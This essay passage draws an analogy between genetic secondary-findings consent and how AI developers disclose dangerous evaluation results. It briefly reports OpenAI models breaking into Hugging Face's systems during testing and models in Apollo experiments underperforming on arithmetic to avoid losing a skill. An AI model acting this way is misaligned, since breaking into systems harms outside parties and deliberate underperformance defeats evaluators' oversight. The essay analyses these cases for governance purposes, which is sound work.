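Letting patients opt out settled the worst problem, since a sick person no longer had to give up a diagnosis to avoid unwanted news. Wolf still objected that patients who say nothing get the search without having agreed to it. The 2015 policy required doctors to warn patients about the consequences of opting out, but not about the consequences of staying in, such as false alarms. Patients also had to accept or refuse the entire list, because the ACMG considered it unfeasible to let them choose particular genes.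 Its members were divided, with 46.2% in favor of letting patients choose and 34.8% against. The ACMG had a reasonable objection to offering 56 separate choices, one for each gene, but that objection doesn't rule out offering three.

The 2013 rule also applied to children, though the usual policy was to wait until they could decide for themselves about testing for diseases that start in adulthood. The ACMG argued that a child with a harmful *BRCA1* variant probably has a parent with it, and that saving the parent's life benefits the child. A family with no known history of the disease might not otherwise think of testing. Wolf and her co-authors answered that the child loses the chance to decide for herself later. ACMG (2014) reported that the members surveyed did not agree on whether the benefits for children outweighed the harms, and the board left the rule unchanged.

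A better way to protect the parents is to offer them the search directly. A parent passes on any given variant only half the time, so a search of the child's genes misses many of the parents' variants. *ACMG Secondary Findings A Review of Patient Choices in Reporting* (2024), a review of 686 families by the laboratory Baylor Genetics, reported 10 in which a parent had a finding that was absent in the patient whose illness had prompted the test.

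### What people choose, and what they think they chose

Avsec and colleagues reviewed nine studies that recorded people's choices about secondary findings, and between 69% and 100% of people agreed to receive them. The choice seems to depend a lot on how much effort it takes:

| How people answered | Number asked | Said yes |
|---|---|---|
| Consent form for cancer gene testing | 3,649 | 98.4% |
| Enrollment in an American health registry | 8,843 | 98.1% |
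| Enrollment in another American study, with an option to refuse genetic results | 1,890 | 94.5% |
| Hypothetical question in Melbourne | 146 | 95% |
| Real offer in Melbourne, with an appointment | 200 | 41% |

The figures for cancer gene testing come from *Analysis of informed consent forms of patients undergoing cancer genetic testing*, and the figures for the 1,890 participants come from *Return of individual research results*. In the second study, the share who refused ranged from 1.9% at Stanford to 16.1% in Durham, North Carolina, and people with no education beyond high school refused more often.

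The Melbourne figures are the most revealing because the same group of patients was asked both questions. Even if everyone who turned down the appointment citing only practical obstacles, such as travel, had said yes, the share accepting would have been only 57%. Ticking a box to say you'd like to know is easy, and many people don't seem to mean much by it.

People also misunderstand what they are agreeing to. In Melbourne, a third of those who answered the questions after counseling were wrong about the scope of the search, and most of these thought it covered every known genetic disease. *Patients offered genomic testing for rare disease and cancer* reports that 67% of 1,030 people correctly answered all three questions about the possible types of result. *Parents' motivations, concerns and understanding of genome sequencing* describes parents who couldn't remember, 4 to 14 weeks later,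 whether they had signed up for secondary findings. One couple thought they could pick the diseases. In the English study of people who received a finding, many had forgotten agreeing to the search.

The strongest evidence against the checkbox comes from the health registry in the table. NHGRI's *NIH researchers find many people want secondary genomic findings after initially refusing* reports that researchers went back to the 165 people who had refused, and about half changed their minds after hearing more. Nearly three quarters of those who changed their minds had believed all along that they'd said yes, so roughly 60 of the 165 refusals were mistakes. The researchers concluded that important findings should be returned by default, with the option to opt out.

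But the researchers only went back to the people who had refused. Another 8,678 had said yes, and if 1% of them had misread the form or would have changed their minds, that's 87 people, about as many as the refusers who confirmed their choice. There are hints that such people exist. Months after the Melbourne patients had made their decision, Martyn and colleagues asked 41 of them whether they regretted it. Three had moderate or high regret, and two of those three had accepted the search, even though it found nothing harmful. The sample is tiny, but the registry study can't rule out the same problem on a larger scale, so its checkboxes may be unreliable for acceptances as well as refusals.

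Refusals are no more stable than consent. In *Cancer genetic testing uptake in the primary care setting*, only two of ten people who had declined testing were sure they would decline again. One man compared the decision to a pop-up request on his computer to share data with the software's developers, which he accepts about half the time.

The consent forms don't help much. *Variation among Consent Forms for Clinical Whole Exome Sequencing* (Fowler, Saunders and Hoffman, 2017) covers forms collected from 18 American laboratories in early 2016, two years after the opt-out vote. Six laboratories searched the ACMG genes unless the patient objected, five searched them only if the patient asked, four offered a choice by type of result, and three didn't offer the search at all. The average form required almost eleven years of schooling to read, although the usual advice is to write for someone with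 eight. Of the 15 laboratories that Baylor Genetics reviewed, 12 apply a default when a patient leaves the question blank, but some of them search by default and others don't.

An all-or-nothing choice fits people's wishes badly. Ploug and Holm (2017), in *Clinical genome sequencing and population preferences for information about ‘incidental’ findings*, asked 797 Danes which of several hypothetical risks they would most want to hear about. The largest group cared most about severity and wanted to know about the worst diseases. About a quarter cared mainly about whether doctors could treat or prevent the disease. For a group of 43 people, severity was a strong reason *not* to know. A patient in this last group might want to hear about a mild risk, but under the ACMG's policy she would have to refuse everything or agree to hear about severe risks too.

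### Who could consent to an unexpected AI result

None of these writers discussed AI, so any lesson for developers is an inference. Three existing arrangements look a bit like consent: the terms users accept, a developer's contract with an outside evaluator, and the developer's own safety framework.

Users accept a chatbot's terms much as the man in *Cancer genetic testing uptake in the primary care setting* treats his pop-ups. Better forms wouldn't solve the problem, because the people in danger are often not users. If a model can break into a hospital's computers, the patients are at risk whether or not they use the chatbot. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face when OpenAI's models broke in, but nobody would read a customer agreement as permission for a break-in. Terms can be of some use when the risk falls on the user. Someone who lets an AI agent operate her computer could give a kind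 of generic consent if the developer explained the kinds of damage such agents have done.

A contract with an outside evaluator is a much better agreement. Both sides understand the subject, and they can settle in advance which tests to run, who receives a surprising result and what the evaluator may publish, though confidentiality terms create problems of their own. The contract resembles the order a hospital sends to a laboratory and has the same limits. For example, the scope that OpenAI set for METR and Redwood Research left out the warnings of May and June. A hospital's order also doesn't replace the patient's consent, and in AI testing the people whom the model might harm haven't consented to anything.

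An AI developer's safety framework is the closest equivalent to a decision made in advance about unknown results, because it sets out what the developer will do if a test turns out badly. But the framework is a promise by the party that holds the information, not permission from the people at risk. A patient who consents to a search of her genes can no longer object that the laboratory searched them. A developer's promise doesn't take away anyone's grounds for objecting in this way. If a model could attack a city's power grid, the residents could still object to its release, even if the developer had followed its framework exactly. The closest equivalent to a framework in genomics is a laboratory's reporting policy, and the ACMG's 2013 rule is an example of experts treating such a policy as a substitute for the patient's agreement.

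The difference between consent and a promise matters most when someone changes their mind. A patient can withdraw her consent because the decision was hers to begin with. Only the person who received a promise can release the one who made it, but developers have kept the power to release themselves from theirs.

### A promise that its author can rewrite

On May 14, 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that the model would soon need. The standard had covered theft by the company's own employees, but the new version excluded those who could get access to the systems that process the model's weights. The change may have been sensible, because a determined employee with legitimate access is very hard to stop. But Anthropic made it just as the old rule was about to become burdensome, and outsiders couldn't tell whether new evidence or the release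 deadline had prompted it.

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to let it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall danger. These conditions are reasonable, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

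The biggest revision came in February 2026. Anthropic's earlier frameworks had committed it to pause if a model became too dangerous for the protections it had ready. In version 3.0, Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and dropped the firm commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that stopping alone would leave the lead to less careful developers. In exchange, it promised regular public reports on the risks of its models, with outside review of some of them. This is arguably an improvement for disclosure, but people who had relied on the commitment to pause lost it without having a say.

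Frameworks need to be revisable, because one that nobody could change would soon be out of date. Google DeepMind revised its framework to add harmful manipulation to its list of dangers, and the ACMG had to revise its recommendations to give patients back their choice. The problem is that a developer can also revise its framework just when following it starts to harm the developer's interests.

Suppose that delaying a model would cost a developer $200 million, openly breaking its framework would cost $500 million in lost trust, and rewriting the framework first would cost $50 million. The developer would rewrite the framework, so its promise would hold only for delays that cost less than $50 million, however much more an open breach would cost.

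A California law in force since January 2026 makes it a little harder for the largest AI developers to rewrite their frameworks. They must follow the frameworks they publish, and they have 30 days to publish any material change and justify it. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the cost of a long delay. The 30-day window is also a weakness, because a developer that changed its framework eight days before a release, as Anthropic did in 2025, could legally wait until after the release to explain why.

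A simple fix would be to judge each model by the framework in force when its testing began. Stricter rules could apply immediately, and looser ones only to later models. Patients already have something like this protection, since a laboratory can't rewrite a consent form after the patient has signed it. But if a rule turned out to be mistaken, the developer would have to hold back a safe model for no reason. An exception could cover such cases if an outside reviewer publicly agreed to it before the release.

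### Deciding before the test

As in genome sequencing, AI developers can decide before a test who will be told which results, though consent itself doesn't carry over. At that stage nobody knows whether the result will be embarrassing, so nobody can shape the rule to suit it, and there is more time to think. Before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff had to interpret each warning while the tests were still running, and nobody connected the warnings. If a plan had sent every warning to one named person with the authority to stop the test, that person would have had a chance to connect them.

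Such a plan can't list every ability a model might turn out to have, just as a doctor can't list every result in a genome. Elias and Annas proposed describing kinds of results instead, and developers can do the same by sorting unexpected findings according to who can act on them. The developer reports a flaw in somebody's software to the people who maintain it. If there are signs that a model has reached an outside system, the developer tells that system's owner within hours. If a model has a new ability that other companies' models will probably soon have, the developer tells the government and those companies. For anything else, the plan should at least name the person who decides and set a deadline.

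Fowler and colleagues checked whether laboratories' consent forms told patients which results the laboratory would leave out of the report, and whether it would contact them again if the interpretation changed. Only half of the forms covered each point. A developer's plan should also cover both, especially the second, because the first account of an incident is often wrong, as OpenAI's was in July.

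The flaw in staged consent also has a counterpart in AI. If a developer contacts a government agency only when it has found something alarming, anyone who learns of the meeting can guess that it has found something. Developers can avoid this more easily than genetics researchers can, because they have to contact only a few agencies rather than thousands of participants. If they met with the agencies every month, even when they had nothing to report, the meeting itself would reveal very little.

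## Where the comparison to patient autonomy fails

A patient who ticks "no" to secondary findings on a consent form is using what ethicists call the right not to know, a claim to refuse information about their own genetic risks. European and United Nations documents have recognized this right since 1997. Hofmann (2016), in *Incidental findings of uncertain significance*, quotes the European version, which entitles people to any information collected about their health but also requires respect for a wish not to know it. Ethicists still disagree about how strong the right is, and some doubt that it is a right. Their arguments bear on AI because they show what must be true of a person and a piece of information for refusal to make sense.

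### Reasons to let a patient refuse

The bioethicist Roberto Andorno defends the right not to know as a form of self-determination. Davies and Savulescu (2021), in *The right not to know*, retell his example of Peter, who takes part in a study and doesn't want to learn whether he has a mutation that may cause Alzheimer's disease. If the researchers tell him anyway, they make a decision about his own life for him, as Schaefer and Savulescu explain in *The Right to Know* (2018), even if they mean well.

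Graeme Laurie, a legal scholar at Edinburgh, starts from privacy instead. He argues that people are entitled to some psychological privacy, which unwelcome news about themselves can invade. In a reply to Andorno, he wrote that their views are compatible but that his also covers harder cases. For example, a woman whose brother takes a genetic test has made no choice that a doctor could respect or violate, but she may still have an interest in being left in peace.

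Other defenders point to distress. Huntington's disease gradually destroys the brain, usually starting in middle age, and has no cure. A patient's child has a 50% chance of developing it. A test can show whether the child will, but Hofmann cites studies in which up to 80% of adults with a family history declined it. A diagnosis can also change how other people behave. Davies and Savulescu mention a study of women who suffered serious harm, including assault and suicide, after testing positive for HIV.

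People are more willing to hear bad news if they can do something about it. In *Genomic information and a person's right not to know*, Flatau, Reitt and colleagues (2018) surveyed 518 people in Germany. When asked about a risk of breast cancer that doctors could treat or prevent, 88% wanted to know, compared with 69% for cancers that nobody could prevent.

### The case against a strong right

Some critics think it is self-defeating for a patient to refuse relevant facts in the name of self-determination, because she needs those facts to run her own life and refusing them leaves part of it to chance. Bortolotti (2012), in *The relative importance of undesirable truths*, answers that someone can remain the author of her own life without such facts.

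Davies and Savulescu give a fuller answer by separating the decision whether to get information from the later decisions that would use it. A woman whose father had Huntington's can know what the disease does and what her odds are, and so make a well-informed choice not to take the test. She will then plan her career and family with less information than she could have had, but few people insist on knowing everything before they make plans. They also compare a modern patient who refuses the test with a woman in the late nineteenth century, when no test existed. If people can't govern their own lives without knowing the result, then nobody at risk of the disease could do so back then, and if not knowing matters only when a test is available, then medical progress has made self-government harder.

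They do set a limit, which they take from the philosopher John Stuart Mill's example of a traveler about to cross an unsafe bridge. A bystander may stop him to make sure he knows about the danger, but must then let him cross. Similarly, a patient has to know roughly what she is refusing.

In *Is There a Right Not to Know Genetic Information about Oneself?*, Berkman weighs who gains and who loses from disclosure instead of arguing from philosophy. His argument covers only serious, treatable and well-established risks, like those on the ACMG list. He thinks very few people would refuse such news, and cites a survey of nearly 5,000 people in which 98% wanted to know about preventable life-threatening diseases. Those who hear it against their wishes would probably recover fairly quickly, since people tend to overestimate how long bad news will upset them. He weighs their distress against the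 harm to patients who refuse by mistake and then die of something treatable. Berkman concludes that doctors should tell patients that they will look for these findings and return them, without asking for a preference. If a patient still objects after thorough counseling, doctors should respect her decision.

The American health registry supports his point about mistaken refusals. His 98% is weaker evidence because the question was hypothetical, and far fewer of the Melbourne patients accepted a real offer than a hypothetical one. People may also value a right they never expect to use. In the German survey, 82% wanted to hear about every disease found by accident, yet 66% opposed letting a doctor ignore a patient's refusal, and another 21% would allow it only in exceptional cases.

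*From a Right to a Preference* (Dive 2021) proposes dropping the word "right" and treating the wish not to know as one consideration among several. *The right not to know and the obligation to know* (Davies 2020) keeps the word but argues that a patient can have a right not to be told something he ought to know. If he refuses a diagnosis, his disease may become much more expensive to treat, and in a public health system other people pay for that. He may be wronging them, but it doesn't follow that his doctor may force the news on him. Davies compares him to a man who behaves badly by hiding his infertility from his wife but still has a right to have his doctor keep it confidential.

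Hofmann thinks both sides overstate their case when a finding is uncertain. His example is Jennifer, a healthy 39-year-old whose grandmother died young of breast cancer. She had no mutation in the two main breast cancer genes, but a wider test found one that can cause stomach cancer. Doctors often advise people with this mutation and a family history of stomach cancer to have their stomachs removed. Jennifer had no such history, and nobody could tell her what the mutation meant for her. Hofmann concludes that patients may refuse results that they can't trust or can't use, and leaves open whether they may refuse better ones. His conclusion is sensible but settles little, because he defines uncertain findings as ones that aren't accurate or useful.

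Vayena and Tasioulas (2013), in *Genetic incidental findings*, deny that the ACMG sacrificed autonomy to medical benefit when it gave patients no way to opt out. In their view, people are autonomous when they can choose freely from a range of worthwhile options. Only a patient who learns of a dangerous variant can choose between surgery, regular scans and doing nothing. They conclude that the rule increased autonomy and that its critics had not shown ignorance to be a worthwhile option. They would still let patients decline the details, but only as a practical concession that might help the scheme work.

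Their argument suits a typical patient, but some patients can be better off not knowing, like the dying man in the example from Wolf and her co-authors. The concession, which lets a patient decline only the details, wouldn't protect him much. He would still learn that the laboratory had found something, and every gene on the list is there because it can cause serious disease.

### A premise both sides share

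Almost everyone in this debate assumes the information is mainly about the person who may refuse it. Andorno lets Peter decide because the result concerns Peter's future, and Laurie wants to protect a person's sense of herself. Among the critics, Berkman weighs the patient's distress against her chance of survival, and Vayena and Tasioulas mainly count the patient's options. Even Davies, who worries about harm to other people, treats that harm as a reason for the patient to choose differently, not as a reason for someone else to choose.

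The argument for letting participants refuse a genetic result assumes that they have a say over it because it is about them. Schaefer and Savulescu use the same reasoning to support a right to demand results. They argue that researchers should report any finding the participant can understand, even if it has no medical use. *The Right to Know and the Right Not to Know Revisited* similarly traces both rights to a person's interest in controlling information about herself.

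Patient autonomy assumes that a result is about the person who receives it. This is mostly true of a genome, although a brother or sister shares about half of the patient's variants. A test for dangerous abilities in an AI model provides very little information about whoever receives the result, and a lot about what might happen to other people.

### Looking for the patient in AI

These ethicists wrote about people and their health, so applying their arguments to AI tests requires deciding who takes the patient's place. The developer, the user, the public and the model itself each have some claim to that role.

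The developer orders the test, pays for it and gets the result. A right not to know would let it tell an evaluator to withhold bad news. But a company has no peace of mind to protect, so it would mainly be avoiding delay, expense and legal liability, while other people would bear most of the harm. Suppose an evaluator finds an ability that has a 10% chance of leading to an attack costing $1 billion, and that the developer, once it knew, would have to spend $20 million to prevent the attack. The expected damage is $100 million, so a developer that had to pay for all of it would want to know. A developer that expected to pay for only 5% would face an expected loss of $5 million, and would save money by not knowing. Mill's traveler may cross the unsafe bridge because he is the one who would fall, whereas this developer would be refusing a warning about a danger mostly to other people.

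A user is more like a patient when the danger is to herself. Someone who lets an AI agent manage her email may not care to read that such agents sometimes delete messages. If only her own messages are at risk, her refusal is about as reasonable as a patient's. A user who ignores a report on a model's hacking skills gives up little protection, because the likely victims are other people. His ignorance does slightly harm others, since informed users can choose safer systems and put pressure on developers, as *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) argues. But his refusal can't excuse the developer from acting. Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, warns that making doctors tell patients about their use of AI might help others avoid accountability when it causes harm. A developer could similarly try to avoid accountability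 by warning users about a danger instead of fixing it.

For many dangerous AI capabilities, the people most at risk are members of the public. One of them can refuse to know by not reading the news, which usually does her little harm, because the engineers who run the power grid can protect her without her help. A surgeon can't do the same for a patient who won't hear about her tumor. But if one person's refusal could stop the announcement, everyone else would go uninformed too. If 500 people each had that power, and each independently had a 1% chance of using it, the chance that nobody would use it is 0.99 to the power of 500, or less than 1%, so the announcement would almost always be stopped.

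Evaluators examine the model, so the result is mainly about the model. But the right not to know is only a right not to be told. For a model, that might mean leaving the result out of its training data and instructions, which would be easy and wouldn't stop the developer from telling everybody else. A right to hide the result from the developer would be far stronger, and it would put the people whom the model could harm at greater risk. Philosophers disagree about whether AI models have interests. Even if models do, a human patient with a dangerous infection often can't stop a doctor from reporting it to the health authorities. In practice, a model's refusal might look like the poor arithmetic in Apollo's experiments, where the models had read that they would lose the skill if they scored high. Evaluators have good reason to treat that as a fault in the test rather than a choice they should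 respect.

### Where the comparison breaks

In medicine, one person usually fills several roles that AI testing divides between different parties:

| | Genome sequencing | Testing an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester examines | The patient's DNA | The model |
| Who agrees to the test | The patient | The developer |
| Who decides what to do about a bad result | The patient, with a doctor's advice | Mostly the developer |
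| Who suffers if nobody acts | The patient, and sometimes relatives | Mostly people outside the company |

The patient's refusal deserves respect largely because she appears in every row. Since no party does so in the AI column, nobody there can claim as convincingly that the matter is their own business.

Refusing to know also puts other people at risk. Davies mentions a hypothetical man who doesn't want to learn whether he has HIV but wants to keep having sex. Hardly anyone would call his ignorance a private matter. A developer that wants to release a model without hearing the test results is in a similar position, but may endanger millions of people.

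Davies would still let many patients refuse information they ought to have, partly because doctors have power over them and can't easily tell a good reason for refusing from a bad one. Davies and Savulescu examine a more extreme version of this argument, which gives patients an absolute veto to protect them from domination by professionals. They reject it because doctors could hardly do their work if every question might reveal something unwanted. The underlying concern about power is reasonable, but in AI it counts against a right to refuse information. The developer has the money, the expertise, the model and the test results, so such a right would protect the stronger party.

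The developer also made the hazard and hopes to profit from it. Doctors don't put harmful variants into their patients, and patients earn nothing by having them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that the risks from advanced AI could stem largely from a few company decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model. A developer that keeps quiet about a dangerous ability is therefore more like a manufacturer that hides a defect than a patient who wants to be left alone.

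Developers' duties to their investors don't solve this problem. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with companies' filings, and counts an incident as missed if no filing named that type of risk. According to the study, a missed incident doesn't prove that a company broke any duty, because what it has to tell investors depends on how much the risk matters to the company as a whole. An attack that closes a hospital for a week could be a disaster for the patients and still not affect a very large company's share price.

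A clinic can ask each patient what they want to hear. Laurie saw some promise in Andorno's idea of a public register where people could record their refusals in advance. Such a register could work because each entry affects only what one person hears. It would not help with a threat to a city's power grid, because engineers can't limit repairs to the residents who wanted to know about the threat.

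One person also cannot waive another's protection. Genomics guidance already applies this principle to children. *The ethics weathervane* (Knoppers and Chadwick, 2015) cites an international group on pediatric research that would not let parents refuse a significant finding if doctors can treat or prevent the disease during childhood. Parents love their children and know them well, so a developer has a much weaker claim than a parent to decide what strangers don't need to know.

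Finally, a patient can't change her genome, which is much of why it can be sensible not to find out about Huntington's. A developer can retrain its model, add protections or decide not to release it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) argues that a developer should not release a model with severe risks that it can't confidently reduce. So before release, "nothing can be done" is almost never a good reason for not wanting to know. It is a slightly better reason once a company has published a model's weights and can't recall the copies, but other people can still prepare, for example by fixing their software.

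The same difference weakens Hofmann's case for not knowing uncertain results. Jennifer could do little about her uncertainty except wait for scientists to study more people with her mutation. A developer with a puzzling result can retest the model the next day, with better tools and more attempts, and can delay the release until it understands the result.

### What the replies can rescue

One could reply that AI only changes who exercises self-determination. People who live with a risk have a collective claim to decide how much of it to accept, as when a legislature sets aircraft safety rules. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes defining acceptable risk as an unsolved problem, and lists affected members of the public among those who should work on it.

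This reply preserves the most attractive idea in patient autonomy, that people who bear a risk should have a say in it, but not the right to refuse information, because a legislature can't set limits on a danger it has never heard of. The closest the public could come to refusing information would be to let officials keep some details secret, such as the methods that Anthropic and OpenAI used against current cryptography. The officials would still have to know them. A vote also isn't the same as each person's consent, because people who voted against accepting a risk still bear it, as do people in other countries who had no vote.

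More of the medical model applies to users, who have an individual claim to be told about dangers to themselves. Schaefer and Savulescu's rule, to report what a person can be expected to understand, would work well here. A sentence saying that an agent has deleted customers' files would help most users more than a long technical report. They could then ignore the warning at their own risk, much as a patient can. But only a small share of the findings that matter mainly endanger people as users of the model, and none of the three findings of 2026 did.

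The third reply is that patients have never had an unlimited right to refuse genomic results. The World Medical Association's declaration on patients' rights, which Hofmann quotes, makes an exception when the information is needed to protect someone else's life. According to *The best interests of the child and the return of results*, the official commentary on the European convention also allows a risk to a third party to outweigh the right not to know. *Return of individual genomic research results* (Thorogood, Dalpé and Knoppers, 2019) reviews laws and policies in 20 countries, some of which go further. In Spain, researchers must report a result, whatever the participant wants, if this is necessary to prevent serious damage to the health of the participant or a relative. French law requires that family members be warned about a severe genetic disorder if the participant refuses to warn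 them.

These rules are a good answer to the objection that genomics has no lessons for AI developers because patients may always refuse. But they make genomics a usable precedent by setting the patient's autonomy aside. They also treat harm to others as an exception, whereas it is the main reason to test a model that can break into computer networks.

The people such a model could harm are more like the patient's relatives than the patient. Relatives didn't order the test, may not know it took place, and depend on someone who has the result to warn or protect them. However, relatives may have their own reasons for not wanting to know. In the German survey, 85% of people would consider telling their relatives about a result that might affect them, but only 58% always wanted to hear such news from a relative. A hospital whose computers are open to attack has no comparable reason to prefer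 ignorance.

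## Warning people who were never tested

Relatives of patients have sued over genetic warnings they never received, and judges have had to decide what doctors owe to people who are not their patients. Biologists have faced a harder version of the same problem, because publishing a dangerous result can help others reproduce it.

### Donna Safer and her father's surgeon

In 1956 the New York surgeon George Pack removed Robert Batkin's colon, which was covered in polyps, one of them cancerous. Batkin had multiple polyposis, an inherited condition that leads to colon cancer unless doctors catch it early. He died in 1964 at 45, when his daughter Donna was ten. His wife later testified that Pack had spoken only of a "blockage" or an "infection", and that he told her not to worry when she asked whether it would affect the children. In 1990 Donna Safer, then 36, learned she had colon cancer and the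 same polyps. The next year she found out about her father's condition from his hospital records, and sued Pack's estate.

The trial judge dismissed the case. Doctors sometimes have to warn people whom an infectious patient might infect, but the judge reasoned that Donna had carried the harmful variant since birth, so nothing her father did could expose her to it.

The appeal court disagreed. In *Donna & Robert Safer vs the Estate of George T. Pack* (1996), the Superior Court of New Jersey found that harm from a genetic threat is essentially as foreseeable as harm from an infectious one. The people at risk are easy to identify, and an early warning can prevent much of the damage. The court therefore required doctors to take "reasonable steps" to get the information to them. Florida's Supreme Court had ruled a year earlier that a doctor meets this duty by warning the patient, who can usually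 be trusted to tell the family. The New Jersey judges refused to say that this would always be enough, but they didn't decide what a doctor should do if the patient forbids any warning. They didn't find Pack liable but sent the case back for trial, partly because an examination Donna had as a child suggested that somebody had told the family about the risk.

In *Avoiding Liability and Other Legal Land Mines in the Evolving Genomics Landscape*, Clayton, Tritell and Thorogood (2023) report that the state's legislature overturned the ruling and that federal privacy rules have largely superseded both decisions. Under those rules, an American doctor generally can't give relatives a patient's health information without consent. New Jersey law makes an exception for blood relatives who need the information for a diagnosis, but only after the patient has died, according to the New York Academy of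 Sciences' *Do physicians have a duty to warn a patient's family*. This exception would have covered Donna, whose father died 26 years before she fell ill.

### A daughter in England

In 2007 an Englishman killed his wife, and a court sent him to a psychiatric hospital. By the summer of 2009 his doctors suspected Huntington's disease, which his two daughters might have inherited. He refused to let anyone tell them, because the news might affect their decisions about having children. One daughter, called ABC in the later court case, was already pregnant. The doctors did not tell her, and she had the baby in April 2010. She learned of the diagnosis that August and tested positive herself in 2013. She sued St George's Healthcare NHS Trust and two other bodies, arguing that she would have ended the pregnancy if she had known.

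The High Court ruled in February 2020. *ABC v St George’s Healthcare NHS Trust & Ors* (Quarterly Medical Law Review, 2020) explains that Mrs Justice Yip recognized a new legal duty to balance the interest of the daughter, ABC, in knowing against her father's interest in secrecy and the public's interest in medical confidentiality. A doctor who weighs these properly may still decide to say nothing. Only the trust that ran the father's hospital owed ABC this duty, because its staff were treating her in family therapy, knew how little support she had, and had foreseen that silence might harm her. The geneticists had met only her father and owed her no duty.

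ABC still lost her case. The father's psychiatrist had consulted a geneticist and other clinicians before deciding not to tell her, according to NHS Resolution's *Case of note*. The expert witnesses disagreed about whether he was right, and under English law a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports his decision. The judge also doubted that a warning would have led to an abortion. ABC would have needed counseling, a test and a result within a few weeks. When her sister became pregnant the following year, ABC knew about the disease and did not want her sister told. Clayton and her co-authors say the court found a doctor liable, but the claim failed.

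The defendants argued that such a duty would damage patients' trust and overwhelm the health service. Yip answered that confidentiality had never been absolute, and the need for a close relationship would keep the number of claims small. She also declined to limit the duty to genetics, since doctors in other fields also come across information that reveals a serious danger to someone else. Mitchell (2020), in *After ABC v St George's*, points out that the new duty is narrower than existing professional guidance.

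The English rule would transfer badly to AI. Under it, a developer whose model can attack hospitals would owe their patients nothing, because it has no close relationship with them. The test for negligence would also be too lenient. It was reasonable to give the psychiatrist some latitude because he had nothing to gain from keeping the father's secret, but a developer weighing strangers' safety against its own launch date has a large stake in the decision. The New Jersey rule, to take reasonable steps to reach the people at risk, is a better starting point because it doesn't depend on knowing them personally.

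### The family as joint owners

Some ethicists would avoid the conflict between patient and relative by treating genetic information as shared by the family. Parker and Lucassen compare it to a joint bank account, as *Exploring the potential duty of care in clinical genomics under UK law* describes. Because nearly every variant runs in a family, they would have doctors share the information with relatives by default, unless this put the patient at risk of serious harm.

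British practice is close to the reverse. Doctors use a patient's result in a relative's care only if the patient agrees, or if withholding it would risk death or serious harm. *Using a genetic test result in the care of family members* adds that doctors are reluctant to break confidentiality even when that risk exists. Quebec's Court of Appeal also put the patient's confidentiality first when it overruled a lower court that had recognized a duty to warn the family.

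According to *Approaching confidentiality at a familial level in genomic medicine*, patients rarely refuse outright to tell their relatives, but they often put it off, or say they will and never do. This favors the joint account, because a clinic that routinely contacts relatives would also reach these patients' families, while a power to override refusals would not.

*Cascade counselling and testing. Recommendations of the European Society of Human Genetics*, published in December 2025, examines two ways to prevent the conflict. A clinic could test only patients who promise to inform their relatives, but this puts pressure on people who need the test, and they can change their minds once they have the result. The clinic could also warn relatives in general terms without naming the patient, but this does little to hide the patient's identity in a small family. If a woman with no siblings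 and one living parent hears that "a close relative" has a harmful variant, she can guess who it is.

### Iceland's *BRCA2* carriers

The problem gets much bigger when a company has genetic information about most of a country's people. More than 160,000 Icelanders have taken part in research by deCODE Genetics, a company in Reykjavik. By combining their genetic data with Icelandic family records that go back centuries, deCODE can infer the variants of people who never gave it a sample, including the dead, as Gitter (2019) describes in *The Ethics of Big Data in Genomics*. Between 0.7% and 0.8% of Icelanders carry a particular *BRCA2* variant that greatly raises their risk of cancer. The company could identify most of these carriers, though they had never asked to know their risk.

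Kári Stefánsson, deCODE's chief executive, wanted to tell them. In 2013 the company asked Iceland's data protection authority for permission to infer the genotypes of roughly 280,000 people and link them to medical records. The authority refused because those people had never consented, according to a GenomeWeb article it later republished (Persónuvernd, 2018). Stefánsson kept arguing, telling a reporter for the Rainforest Journalism Fund that when someone goes missing in the highlands, Iceland sends out hundreds of searchers without asking the lost person's permission.

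The comparison to a lost hiker conveys the urgency, but rescuers can't ask a lost hiker what he wants, whereas deCODE could have reached the carriers and asked them. Writing only to carriers to ask whether they wanted to know would have told them they were carriers, but a letter to every adult in Iceland would have avoided this.

The government considered three options: say nothing, announce that the information exists and let people ask for it, or contact the carriers directly. In 2018, a health ministry committee chose the second and suggested a public website. It opposed telling people who hadn't asked, because they had a right not to know. Stefánsson had already resigned from the committee. deCODE opened its own website on the day the committee published its opinion.

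Stefansdottir, Thorolfsdottir and colleagues (2020), in *Web-based return of BRCA2 research results*, followed the first year:

| By the end of May 2019 | People |
|---|---|
| Registered on the website | Over 46,000 (19% of adults of Icelandic origin) |
| Received a message that their result was ready | About 34,000 |
| Had the variant | 352 |
| Of those, contacted the hospital's genetic counselors | 195 |
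| Relatives who then also asked for counseling and a test | 129 |

These figures imply about 242,000 adults, of whom about 1,700 to 1,900 are carriers, so the website had found about a fifth of the carriers. It reached people whom ordinary care would probably have missed. Of the 172 carriers who told counselors whether they had known about the variant in their family, 98 had not. Among 85 who described their feelings about the news, 54 reacted negatively and 26 positively, though many said later that they were grateful. Staff at the breast clinic found women who had learned through the website more worried than those who had seen a counselor before the test.

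It is unclear whether the other four fifths would have wanted to know. Stefánsson cited a survey in which 97% of women approved of using existing research data to inform carriers, but the women were attending a cancer prevention clinic, so they had already chosen to look for cancer. *Germline mutations in BRCA1 and BRCA2 incidentally revealed* offers more direct evidence from a breast cancer study that had never asked its participants about this. The researchers came across harmful variants in ten participants and contacted seven of them and the relatives of the three who had died. Eight of the ten carriers or families accepted the information. This is encouraging, but the sample is too small to show much about what a whole country would want.

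The compromise of 2018 still holds for old results, but the default is about to change for new ones. *Tillaga til þingsályktunar um einstaklingssniðna heilbrigðisþjónustu* (2026), a draft parliamentary resolution on personalized health care from Iceland's Minister of Health, explains that researchers may currently tell participants about a variant only if those participants signed a consent form beforehand. A new European regulation on health data will require researchers to pass on important new findings unless the participant has opted out. Disclosing results already in the databases will still require consent, which people could give through a website like deCODE's.

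The draft also shows how arbitrary the old system could be. Two Icelandic research groups studied inherited high cholesterol, and whether a carrier got treatment in time could depend on which study she had joined. The Icelandic Heart Association could inform carriers because its participants had agreed to it, but deCODE could not because it hadn't included informing them in its application to the ethics committee.

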